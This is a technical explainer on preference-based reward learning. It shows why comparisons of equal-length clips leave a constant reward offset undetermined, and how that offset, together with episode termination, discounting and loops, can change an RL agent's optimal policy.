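# Constant reward offsets, episode length and termination in preference-based reward learning

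## Learning a reward from comparisons of short clips

Preference-based reward learning is a reinforcement learning method for training an agent when nobody has written its goal as a formula. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and pick the better clip in each pair. A program fits a numerical reward function to those choices, and the agent then learns by trial and error to collect as much of the fitted reward as it can. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but would struggle to demonstrate or specify it.

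The idea is older than deep learning, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it to large neural networks, and most later work followed its approach. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents that received the tasks' true rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

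### A corridor three steps long

A small task can introduce the vocabulary. An agent moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered by their distance from the goal, which is cell 0. The agent starts in cell 3. At each time step it takes one of two actions, forward, which moves it one cell closer to the goal, or back, which moves it one cell further away. Cell 3 has a wall behind it, so if the agent goes back from there, it bumps into the wall and stays where it is.

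The state is the agent's current cell. A transition consists of a state, the action the agent takes there and the next state. Each transition has a numerical reward, which in this corridor is always −1, even for the step that reaches the goal. An episode is one run from start to finish, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Walking straight to the goal takes three transitions and gives a return of −3. Going forward, back, and then straight to the goal takes five transitions and gives −5. If the agent bumps against the wall forever, its return is −∞. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which here is to always move forward. A state's value under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards,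 so under the best policy cells 3, 2 and 1 have values −3, −2 and −1.

Many systems also use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the direct walk is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 and the five-step detour about −4.10, so the direct walk still ranks higher. The corridor example uses γ = 1, which means no discounting, to keep the arithmetic simple.

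In this version somebody sat down and typed −1. Now suppose nobody did, and the reward has to come from people watching clips.

### From clips to a fitted reward

At first, the agent acts more or less at random, and the system records what happens. The system then cuts the recordings into segments, which are short runs of consecutive states and actions. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, count a segment's length in transitions, so a segment of length 2 contains two actions and three states. They also assume, as is usual, that the two segments in a pair have equal length.

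A person then chooses the better of two clips. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, each clip lasted one to two seconds, and the hired raters took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the system discarded the pair. The two clips generally started from different states, so raters were often judging the situations as well as the behavior.

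Fitting a reward to these answers requires an assumption about where the answers come from. The standard one is that people respond to the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment. Write $\hat r$ for the candidate reward function and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum it gives to a segment σ of length k:

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \hat r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The logistic comparison model then turns the difference between two such scores into a probability that a person prefers the first segment:

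$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma_1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma_1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma_2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[\hat R(\sigma_1) - \hat R(\sigma_2)]\right)}$$

If two clips have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip a probability of about 0.73, and a lead of 3 about 0.95. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues compare to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

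The fit itself is by maximum likelihood: among the candidate reward functions, find the one under which the answers people actually gave were most probable. The probability of the whole set of answers is a product of one factor per answer, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Flip the sign and the result is the cross-entropy loss, which the program minimises:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \mu)} \left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\right]$$

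The pair μ records the answer. It is (1, 0) if the person preferred the first segment, (0, 1) if the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

In the corridor example, suppose a rater compares two clips of length 2 that both start in cell 3. In clip A the agent goes forward twice and ends next to the goal. In clip B it goes forward and then back, ending where it began. The rater picks A. If a candidate reward gives +0.5 for every forward move and −0.5 for every back move, clip A scores 1 and clip B scores 0. The model then assigns a probability of 0.73 to the rater's answer, and the loss on this pair is 0.31. Had the rater picked B, the loss would have been 1.31. A candidate that gives the same reward for both moves scores the clips equally and has a loss of 0.69 whichever clip the rater picks, so the fitting procedure favours the first candidate.

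The corridor's own reward is one of the candidates that give both moves the same value. At −1 per move, it scores each clip at −2 and predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. Knox and colleagues use almost exactly this pair of clips to argue against the partial-return assumption, since they suspect that most people would prefer the clip that makes progress. Their alternative scores a segment by how far its actions fall short of the best available ones, but the partial-return version remains the default.

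Practical systems adjust the formula slightly. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the right answer is obvious, so the predicted probability cannot exceed 0.95. Other versions divide the score difference by a temperature, which controls how sharply preferences follow scores. Rescaling all the rewards has the same effect, so Knox and colleagues mostly leave the temperature out. Systems usually sum the rewards in a clip without discounting, even when the agent later trains with a discount factor. Christiano and colleagues interpret this as assuming that the rater does not care when things happen within the clip.

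The last step is to train a policy on the fitted reward, using any suitable reinforcement-learning algorithm. As usual, the algorithm receives a number for each transition and searches for the policy that maximizes the expected total. It has no access to the raters, so it can't use anything they meant that the fitted reward fails to capture.

The 2017 system repeated these steps in a loop. As the agent improved, it produced new behaviour, the system cut new clips from it, and the new answers refined the reward. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent sometimes exploited what the model had missed. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced very long rallies.

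Research from 2026 still follows the recipe, but the source of the clips and the judge vary. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) works offline, so the agent cannot gather new experience. Instead, the fitted reward is used to label a fixed set of old transitions, and a standard algorithm learns a policy from them. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy, as the 2017 system did, but uses a vision-language model instead of a person to judge the clips. *UBP2* (2026) focuses on using a limited number of comparisons well, and *PrefO2O* (2026) again fits its reward to summed scores with the cross-entropy loss. *UBP2* and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* each use segments of equal length, which is important for what follows.

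### How episodes end

Whether a task has an end affects policy training but not reward fitting.

A continuing task, such as keeping a building at 20 degrees with a thermostat, has no final step. In a fixed-horizon task, every episode lasts the same number of steps whatever the agent does. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library for imitation and reward learning, gives HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, as an example. Knox and colleagues define a variable-horizon task as one with at least one state from which trajectories of different lengths are possible. Episodes in such a task may end in success, as when the car in the MountainCar benchmark reaches the top of its hill, or in failure, as when the pole in CartPole falls over.

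The corridor is a variable-horizon task because an episode can take three steps, four if the agent bumps into the wall once, or any larger number. A designer could make it a fixed-horizon task by running every episode for exactly ten steps and letting the agent stand on the goal for the remaining steps. The designer would then have to decide how much reward to give for each step spent standing on the goal, a question that never seems to come up in the variable-horizon version.

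A second distinction is between termination and truncation. Termination is an ending that belongs to the task, such as reaching the goal or falling over, while truncation is a cut-off that someone adds for convenience. An untrained agent in the corridor might shuffle back and forth for hours, so an engineer would stop the run after, say, 100 steps. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, which explains a change to the foundation's widely used interface for reinforcement-learning environments, likewise says that time limits prevent the agent from wandering in circles forever.

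A time limit can also be a termination. If the task is to get as far as possible in 30 seconds, the episode terminates at 30 seconds, and the agent needs to know how much time it has left. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated hopping robot under both kinds of limit. When the limit was part of the task and the agent was told the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward in the last moments and fall. When the limit was only a training convenience and the algorithm treated it as a truncation, an agent trained on episodes of just 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

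Treating it as one means estimating what would have come next. Many algorithms learn a value for each state by updating it towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state:

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - \text{terminated})\,V(s')$$

The factor in brackets is 1 on an ordinary step and at a truncation, so the target includes future reward, and 0 at a termination. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this rule as standard practice. Suppose the 100-step limit falls just as the agent moves from cell 3 to cell 2. The best policy would still need two steps from there, so the correct target is −1 + (−2) = −3. Code that mistakes the cut-off for a termination computes −1 instead, which makes being cut off look better than it is. This mistake was common enough that Gymnasium now reports the two kinds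 of ending separately, instead of using a single "done" signal as older versions did, as the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains.

Standard reinforcement learning counts nothing after termination, which is the same as adding a reward of zero for every later step. This is an assumption, because zero is a definite position on the reward scale. Pardo and colleagues make it explicit by picturing an ended episode as one that continues in an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that algorithms which learn rewards from demonstrations commonly make the same assumption, often implicitly, and finds that the handling of this state matters a great deal when rewards are learned.

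With a hand-written reward, the zero that follows the goal does little harm, because whoever typed −1 for each step in the corridor already thought of a step as worse than being finished. A fitted reward has no such intention behind it. The candidate that gave +0.5 for a forward move and −0.5 for a back move assigned the rater's answer a probability of 0.73. Rewards of −1 and −2 give the same probability, as do +2 and +1, because the formula uses only the difference between the two clips' scores. Yet every step is worse than the zero after the goal under −1 and −2, and better than it under +2 and +1.

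Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore give no information about a constant added to every reward. But when episodes can vary in length, that constant can determine whether the trained agent walks to the goal or stays in the corridor as long as it can.

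## What comparisons of equal-length segments leave undetermined

### Why the constant cancels

Take any reward function r and raise it by the same number c on every transition. This number, which may be negative, is the constant offset. A segment of n transitions contains n copies of it, so its partial return becomes

$$R'(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} (r_t + c) = R(\sigma) + cn$$

The other segment in the pair also has n transitions and also gains cn, so subtracting one score from the other removes the offset:

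$$R'(\sigma_1) - R'(\sigma_2) = [R(\sigma_1) + cn] - [R(\sigma_2) + cn] = R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2)$$

The logistic comparison model uses only this difference, so the raised reward function gives every possible answer the same probability as the original. The likelihood of any dataset, and therefore the cross-entropy loss, is also the same.

If the system discounts rewards within a clip, the copy of c at step t counts for γ^t c, and each segment gains

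$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

This amount depends on n and γ but not on what happens in the clip, so it cancels as well.

Suppose segment A has rewards −1 and +4, and segment B has −1 and −1. Their undiscounted scores are 3 and −2, a difference of 5, and the model predicts that raters choose A 99.3% of the time. Adding 10 to every reward gives A 9 and 14 and B 9 and 9, so the scores become 23 and 18, which still differ by 5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the difference is 4.5 before and after the change.

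Collecting more labels does not determine the constant. Knox and colleagues test comparison models on an idealised dataset in which every possible pair of n-step segments appears infinitely often. They call a model identifiable if every reward function that best fits this dataset has the same optimal policies as the reward that generated the labels. The partial-return model fails this test in variable-horizon tasks because reward functions that differ only by a constant fit the dataset equally well but can have different optimal policies. Researchers have long known about this insensitivity to the constant; Knox and colleagues list Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper among those that acknowledge it.

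Choosing the comparisons more cleverly doesn't help determine c either. *UBP2* uses a limited labelling budget on pairs that should be informative, but both segments in a pair have the same length L, so no such pair is informative about c. Varying the length from one pair to the next, such as comparing ten steps with ten and then fifty with fifty, doesn't help because c still cancels within each pair. Nor does using a more varied panel of raters. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) fits one reward to the answers of several raters who differ in reliability, but its likelihood depends on each rater's reliability multiplied by the difference in return, which doesn't contain c.

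Comparisons of segments with unequal lengths do carry information about c. If we cut segment B to its first step, its score is −1, and the difference from A is 3 − (−1) = 4. Adding 10 to every reward raises the difference to 23 − 9 = 14. In general, adding c makes it 4 + c, because A has one more step than B. If raters choose A 98.2% of the time, the model implies a difference of 4, so c must be 0. With c = −10, the model would predict that they choose A only about 0.25% of the time. This inference depends on the assumption that people judge clips by their partial returns, which is more doubtful when one clip is visibly shorter.

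Early termination can have the same effect. If a clip runs past the end of the episode and the system counts the remaining transitions as zero, it adds c only to the steps before the absorbing state. Two clips with the same nominal length can then include c a different number of times.

### A flat direction in the fit

The same fact has a geometric form, which shows what a training program does with the freedom. Suppose the reward is a table with one weight for each kind of transition. Write w for the list of weights and x for the list of counts, which records how often each kind of transition occurs in a segment. The partial return is then w · x, and the model's prediction depends on

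$$w \cdot (x_1 - x_2)$$

The counts in each segment add up to n, so the entries of x₁ − x₂ add up to zero, which means x₁ − x₂ is always orthogonal to the vector (1, 1, …, 1). Adding c to every weight moves w along that vector, so the loss stays constant. If w minimizes the loss, then so does w + c(1, 1, …, 1) for every real number c.

The corridor has two kinds of move, forward with weight f and back with weight b. The clip with two forward moves has counts (2, 0), and the clip with one of each has counts (1, 1). Their difference is (1, −1), and the difference between any other two clips of equal length is a multiple of this. The raters' answers can therefore determine f − b but not f + b. If 73% of raters prefer the first clip, the best fit has f − b = 1, and all pairs of weights with this difference fit equally well.

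The starting weights decide where on the line the program stops. For one comparison, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_w \text{loss} = \left[P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) - \mu_1\right](x_1 - x_2)$$

Its entries also add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the weights. Starting both weights at 0 leads to corridor rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, starting both at −1.5 leads to −1 and −2, and starting both at +1.5 leads to 2 and 1. These are the three corridor rewards compared earlier.

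If a neural network's last operation adds a bias to every reward, the gradient for that bias is zero, because the n copies of it in one clip cancel the n copies in the other. But the network's other parameters can raise or lower its average output as a side effect of fitting the differences. The constant can therefore drift during training, and its final value depends on the initial weights, the order of the data and the optimiser. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can reach equal losses with different constants.

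Reward models in an ensemble can also differ by constant offsets. A system fits these models to the same answers and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Some of the disagreement between their raw rewards may come only from different offsets, which more equal-length comparisons will not reliably remove. Comparing the models' predicted preferences between equal-length segments avoids this problem because the offsets cancel.

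A linear reward built from hand-chosen features has the flat direction only if some weighting of the features gives the same value on every transition. For example, if every cell of a delivery map has exactly one road surface and the reward has one weight per surface, raising all the weights by c raises every reward by c. If the corridor's designer instead includes a weight for forward moves but none for back moves, a back move is worth zero by construction, and the fit has a unique answer, f = 1 and b = 0. The constant then comes from the designer's choice of features, perhaps made without noticing this effect, rather than from the comparisons. In this case, it makes every forward step worth more than having finished.

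*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which fits a linear reward in a similar delivery task, mentions that a policy trained on a poorly learned reward can avoid terminal states forever, for a return of −∞. For this reason, the experimenters used a discount factor of 0.999 when computing policies. A wrong constant is one way a reward can be poorly learned.

The scale of the rewards, unlike c, can be estimated from how often raters make mistakes. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worthwhile if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. If raters always prefer the clip with the higher score, they rank the prize above 0 and 0 above −10 in both cases, so their answers cannot distinguish the two. If they make mistakes at the rates the logistic model predicts, they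 choose 0 over the prize about once in 60,000 comparisons when the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 when it is 9. Enough labels would reveal this difference, though measuring it directly would take an impractical number.

### Potential shaping, and why it fails at the end of an episode

An offset that escapes every comparison would be harmless if it never changed the best policy, and there is a respectable argument that it doesn't. It comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. A careless bonus can replace the original goal with a new one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this sort to bonuses that lack a particular form. The safe form uses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds

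$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward of each transition. When we add up these terms along n steps with discounting, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. Every trajectory from the same starting state then gains the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies does not change.

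Adding a constant c to every reward is potential-based shaping with Φ(s) = −c/(1−γ) in every state, which makes the shaping term F equal c on every transition. Müller and Kudenko (2025) state the same equivalence in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. So in a discounted task without terminal states, the constant that the comparisons leave undetermined does not affect which policy is best.

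If the episode can end, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer vanishes. It depends on when and where the episode stops, so it can change which policy is best, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains. The usual remedy, which that paper credits to Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, is to require a potential of zero in every terminal state. With that condition, a transition from an ordinary state into a terminal one receives

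$$\gamma \cdot 0 - \left(-\frac{c}{1-\gamma}\right) = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

Harmless shaping therefore adds c to every transition except the last, and c/(1−γ) to the last. This larger final term is the discounted sum of every c the agent would have received from that transition onward if the episode had never ended. A constant offset in a fitted reward adds only c to the final transition, so an episode of T steps gains c(1−γ^T)/(1−γ), which depends on T.

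In the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and c = 2, the offset raises the reward for each step from −1 to +1. Shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged would add 20 to the final step.

| Reward | Return, three-step walk | Return, five-step detour | Return, never arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | −2.71 | −4.10 | −10 |
| 2 added to every step | 2.71 | 4.10 | 10 |
| 2 added to every step but the last, 20 to the last | 17.29 | 15.90 | 10 |

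The shaped reward in the bottom row adds 20 to every return, so it keeps the original order. The constant offset in the middle row reverses that order.

Müller and Kudenko point out that an earlier analysis of constant reward shifts left out the terminal condition. To speed up learning, their own method shifts every reward except those for moves into terminal states. With γ = 0.99, correcting for an offset of 1 requires adding 100 to the reward on the last step. Müller and Kudenko warn that such large terminal values can lead an agent to explore mainly by ending episodes wherever it can, or to avoid every terminal state, including the goal. The correction's guarantee about the best policy therefore does not ensure that an agent can easily learn it.

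They apply the zero condition to truncations as well. This is correct if the algorithm treats a time limit as a termination. If it instead adds an estimate of the value beyond the cut-off, that estimate already includes the later copies of c, so no correction is needed.

Without discounting, the formula −c/(1−γ) divides by zero, so we need a different potential. Let L(s) be the number of steps left from state s, and let the potential be −cL(s). Each transition reduces L by one, so shaping adds c every time, and the potential reaches zero at the end as required. This works only if every path from s to the end has the same length, so that L(s) is a single number. Fixed-length episodes meet this condition if the state includes the time. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies rewards inferred from demonstrations, uses time-dependent potentials of this kind, set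 to zero after the last step. The corridor doesn't meet the condition, because an agent in cell 1 may be one step from finishing or three.

The same condition appears in transport research. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models that infer travellers' motives from their routes, treats constant reward shifts as harmless only when the horizon is fixed or episode length is otherwise controlled.

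Fitting a reward function to preferences does not add the c/(1−γ) on the final step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that learning a potential from data does not guarantee that it is zero at termination, so the designer has to set it to zero there.

### What whole trajectories and free-length fragments determine

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out what several kinds of data can determine about a reward function when the supply is infinite. Their results on comparisons look more reassuring than the cancellation above because their analysis allows different comparisons.

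One result concerns trajectory fragments, their term for segments. If noisy raters following the logistic model compare all possible fragments, their answers determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. The proof compares a fragment of length one with a fragment of length zero, which is just a state in which nothing happens. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so the probability P that raters prefer the single transition gives its reward directly:

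$$R(s, a, s') = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

Here β is the inverse temperature, which the theorem assumes is known. Skalse and colleagues note that the result depends on these comparisons being very flexible. A system that only shows people pairs of equal-length clips doesn't satisfy the theorem's premise, and people never make the one comparison that would reveal c.

Their other result covers comparisons of complete trajectories from a starting state. These comparisons determine the reward up to potential shaping in which all starting states have the same potential k. They also leave undetermined the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach. The shaping subtracts k from the return of every trajectory, which comparisons cannot detect because they only determine each return relative to that of a reference trajectory.

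This leaves more than a single constant undetermined, because the potentials of all other non-terminal states can vary, but that variation does not change which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues define terminal states as having zero reward and require their potential to be zero too. In a task where episodes from the start can last three steps or five, a constant offset c adds 3c to the return of one trajectory and 5c to the other. Comparisons of complete trajectories can therefore determine c in the same tasks where it affects the best policy.

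That conclusion depends on the reward being zero after termination. If the absorbing state also had a fitted reward, and c were added there too, every trajectory would be an endless series of transitions with c added to each. Comparisons could not determine c, but with discounting it would not change how policies rank. Equal-length segments cause a problem because the fitted rewards can shift together while the reward after termination stays fixed at zero.

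Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in a fixed environment, noisy comparisons of either fragments or complete trajectories are enough to compute an optimal policy. For fragments, this holds only if their lengths can differ, and they leave the effect of minimum and maximum lengths to future work. The equal-length case can be partly worked out directly. If each clip is a single live transition, noisy comparisons of all pairs determine every difference between rewards, leaving only a constant added to all of them undetermined. Longer clips also leave this constant undetermined, and in some tasks they leave more. For example, if an agent can only move back and forth between two rooms, every two-step clip contains one trip each way, so undiscounted comparisons cannot separate the reward for going out from the reward for coming back.

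## When the missing constant changes what the agent does

Whether the unknown constant matters depends on the task. A builder can often check before collecting any labels by working out how long the rest of the episode can last from each state. The constant is harmless if every state allows only one remaining length, but if some state allows several, a large enough constant can change which policy is best.

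### The same-length condition

Knox and colleagues argue that a constant offset is harmless when all trajectories from a state s have the same number of transitions, T(s). Adding c to every reward then adds c·T(s) to the return of each trajectory from s, and therefore to the expected return of every policy from s, so the best policy stays the best. This condition covers discounted tasks without endings and fixed-length episodes in which the state includes the time, both of which potential shaping already showed to be safe.

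For the other case, write J(π) for the expected return of policy π and N(π) for its expected number of live steps, the transitions before the episode ends. With no discounting, the offset changes the expected return to

$$J_c(\pi) = J(\pi) + c\,N(\pi)$$

If these expected lengths are all finite but differ between policies, then at least one policy lasts longer or ends sooner, on average, than the best policy. A large enough positive c puts a longer-lasting policy ahead of the original best, and a sufficiently negative c does the same for one that ends sooner.

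The formula also shows that the simple test is slightly too strict. If the episode ends with probability 1/10 after each step, whatever the agent does, then episodes vary in length but every policy has N = 10 and gains 10c. The constant can change what the agent does only when the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts, as they usually do when a task ends in success or failure.

### How large the offset has to be

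Compare two behaviours. One ends the episode after L steps with return R_end, and the other stays until step H, where H is larger than L, with return R_stay. After adding c to every reward, staying is better if

$$R_{\text{stay}} + cH > R_{\text{end}} + cL, \quad\text{that is,}\quad c > \frac{R_{\text{end}} - R_{\text{stay}}}{H - L}$$

The numerator is what the agent loses by staying, and the denominator is the number of extra steps over which the offset can make up for that loss.

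If the corridor has a ten-step limit that counts as a termination, the direct walk returns −3 in three steps and staying away from the goal returns −10 in ten. The two returns are equal at an offset of (−3 + 10)/7 = 1, which turns each −1 into 0. Above that, every step has a positive reward, so the agent does best to use all ten.

With a bonus of 50 on the step that reaches the goal, the direct walk returns 47. The constant at which walking straight there and never arriving have equal returns rises to (47 + 10)/7, or about 8.1. But an agent that knows the time can also loiter for seven steps and then walk to the goal, arriving on step ten.

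| Offset c | Walk straight to the goal | Loiter, then arrive on step ten | Never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 40 | −10 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 62 | 90 | 40 |
| 9 | 74 | 130 | 80 |

Loitering overtakes the direct walk at c = 1, as it did without the bonus, because the agent still collects the 50 at the end. The figure of 8.1 applies to an agent that must choose one fixed action for each cell. Such an agent either goes forward in every cell and arrives in three steps, or goes back in at least one and never arrives.

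A balancing task has the opposite problem. Suppose a robot earns +1 for every step it stays upright, the episode lasts at most 100 steps, and the fastest possible fall takes 10. Falling as fast as possible returns 10 and staying up returns 100, so the two returns become equal when the offset is (10 − 100)/90 = −1 per step. If the fitted reward is more than 1 too low on every step, the best policy is to fall as fast as possible. A penalty of 50 for falling moves this threshold to about −1.56. Unlike the goal bonus in the corridor, this penalty protects against the offset, because the robot can avoid it only by staying up for the whole episode.

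### Loops

A loop is a sequence of actions that brings the agent back to the state where it started. Without a time limit, and still without discounting, repeating a loop forever gives an infinite return if the rewards around it add up to something positive. Reaching the goal gives a finite return, however large the goal reward is, so the loop always has the higher return. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem. They note that suitable loops are common, since an agent that can walk in a circle or stay where it is has one. In the corridor, bumping against the wall is a loop of one step.

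If every loop has a negative total reward, an episode that never ends has a return of −∞, so the best policy reaches a terminal state whenever one is reachable.

Adding c to every reward raises the total of a k-step loop by ck. A loop with an average reward of m per step therefore has a positive total reward once c exceeds −m, and the loop with the highest average sets the threshold for the whole task. As the time limit grows, the tipping-point formula approaches the same threshold. In the corridor with the goal bonus, the tipping point between walking straight to the goal and never reaching it is 8.1 for a limit of 10 steps, 1.52 for 100 and 1.05 for 1,000. It falls because the bonus stays at 50 while a longer limit gives the offset more steps to outweigh it.

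Knox and colleagues' delivery task shows how small the safe margin for an offset can be. An agent moves over a grid of road cells, where a white cell gives −1 and a brick cell −2. Reaching the destination gives +50, running into a sheep gives −50, and either ends the episode. Moving back and forth between two plain white cells gives a positive reward per step once the offset c exceeds 1. Some cells also contain a coin worth +1, which stays there after the agent passes over it. If two white cells with coins are next to each other, moving between them gives a total reward of zero, so any positive offset is enough to keep the agent there forever.

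A negative offset can prevent deliveries only if the episode can end in some way other than reaching the destination, such as running into a sheep. Suppose the destination is ten moves away over white road and a sheep is one move away. The delivery returns 41 and the sheep −50. If the offset per step is below −91/9, or about −10.1, the best policy is to run into the sheep. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) gives a household example in which a robot breaks the glass it was supposed to pick up. The episode ends because the task has become impossible, and if every step has a negative reward, breaking the glass may lose the least reward.

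### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ below 1, an endless loop has a finite return. If the loop gives a reward of r on every step, its return is r/(1−γ), so a large enough goal reward can exceed it. Knox and Stone give the example of a loop that averages a reward of 0.5 per step, which has a return of about 50 at γ = 0.99.

Suppose every step pays r, including the one into the goal, and that reaching the goal pays an additional bonus B. An agent next to the goal can step in and collect r + B, or stay away forever and collect r/(1−γ). Staying away is better when

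$$r > \frac{B\,(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}$$

For B = 50, this threshold is about 5.6 at γ = 0.9, 0.51 at γ = 0.99 and 0.05 at γ = 0.999. Each step in the corridor starts with a reward of −1, so the offsets needed to reach the threshold are about 6.6, 1.51 and 1.05. Many systems train with γ = 0.99 or higher, where discounting allows only a fairly small error in the constant.

Without a bonus, the threshold is r = 0 for every discount factor above zero. Discounting reduces how much the agent gains by staying, but a positive reward at each step is still better than the zero that follows the goal. The problem disappears entirely only at γ = 0, where the agent maximizes just its next reward and the constant raises that reward equally for every action. The reward function then has to identify the right action in each state, because the agent does not take into account a goal several steps away.

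### Survival bonuses and step costs

Designers sometimes add a constant on purpose. A survival bonus is a positive reward for each live step, used for example to encourage a simulated walking robot to stay on its feet. A step penalty is a negative reward for each live step, used when the agent should finish a task quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues describe both as features of ordinary hand-written rewards. These constants are the part of the reward that comparisons between equally long stretches of live steps cannot recover.

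A hopping robot, for example, might have an intended reward equal to its forward speed plus a survival bonus of 1. Raters compare clips of equal length in which it stays upright, and the learned reward weights speed correctly but has a constant of −1 instead of +1. A robot that hops at speed 3 still earns 2 per step, so hopping well remains the best policy. But a beginner that only manages a speed of 0.2 earns −0.8 per step, so it does better by falling over and ending the episode. Training may never get past that stage. An offset too small to reach the tipping point can therefore still do damage, because the tipping point is defined by the best available behaviours, which an untrained agent hasn't learned yet.

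### Rewards that people give directly

In an older method of teaching agents, a person watches the agent and presses one key for reward and another for punishment, and a program fits a reward function to the key presses. Unlike comparisons, these signals have a zero point, since the keys stand for +1 and −1. Knox and Stone found that 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment in total, and the remaining one gave equal amounts. Of these trainers, 27 taught agents to play Tetris and 19 taught them the MountainCar task. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

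When rewards lean positive, the agent is likely to have loops available that earn net positive reward. Knox and Stone trained new agents on the reward functions fitted to the 19 MountainCar trainers, using discount factors from 0 to 1 and cutting off episodes after 400 steps. All 19 reward functions led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. Yet for every trainer, the agent collected more of the fitted reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The learning algorithm was working, but the policy it found was to drive around without reaching the top of the hill. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and all five were going in circles.

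These people had trained agents that considered only the next reward, and they might have trained a more far-sighted agent differently. In a second experiment, 42 people recruited online therefore trained an agent that was already using the discount factor under test. The task was a maze with 30 cells and a shortest path of 19 moves. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006), although each setting had only seven to ten trainers.

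At γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, most people adapted by punishing more than they rewarded, and one trainer at γ = 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. This often wasn't enough, because a reward function can be negative on average and still contain a loop with a positive total. Of the 42 fitted reward functions, 35 had at least one such loop, including half of the functions from people who had mostly punished.

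Knox and Stone first published these two experiments in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, where they recommended heavy discounting and suggested trying a task without endings. The 2014 article tried such a task by sending the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal and continuing to count its rewards. Every trajectory then has the same infinite length, so adding a constant to every reward cannot change the best policy. In the new experiment, with 107 trainers, success no longer fell as the discount factor rose from 0 to 0.99, and γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success.

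The far-sighted agents also learned more about the goal. Of the 19 successfully trained at γ = 0.99, 18 could reach it from each of ten cells off the usual route. When Knox and Stone blocked that route, nine of the 19 found another way, while no agent trained with γ below 0.9 did. These advantages are a good reason not to solve the problem by setting γ to zero.

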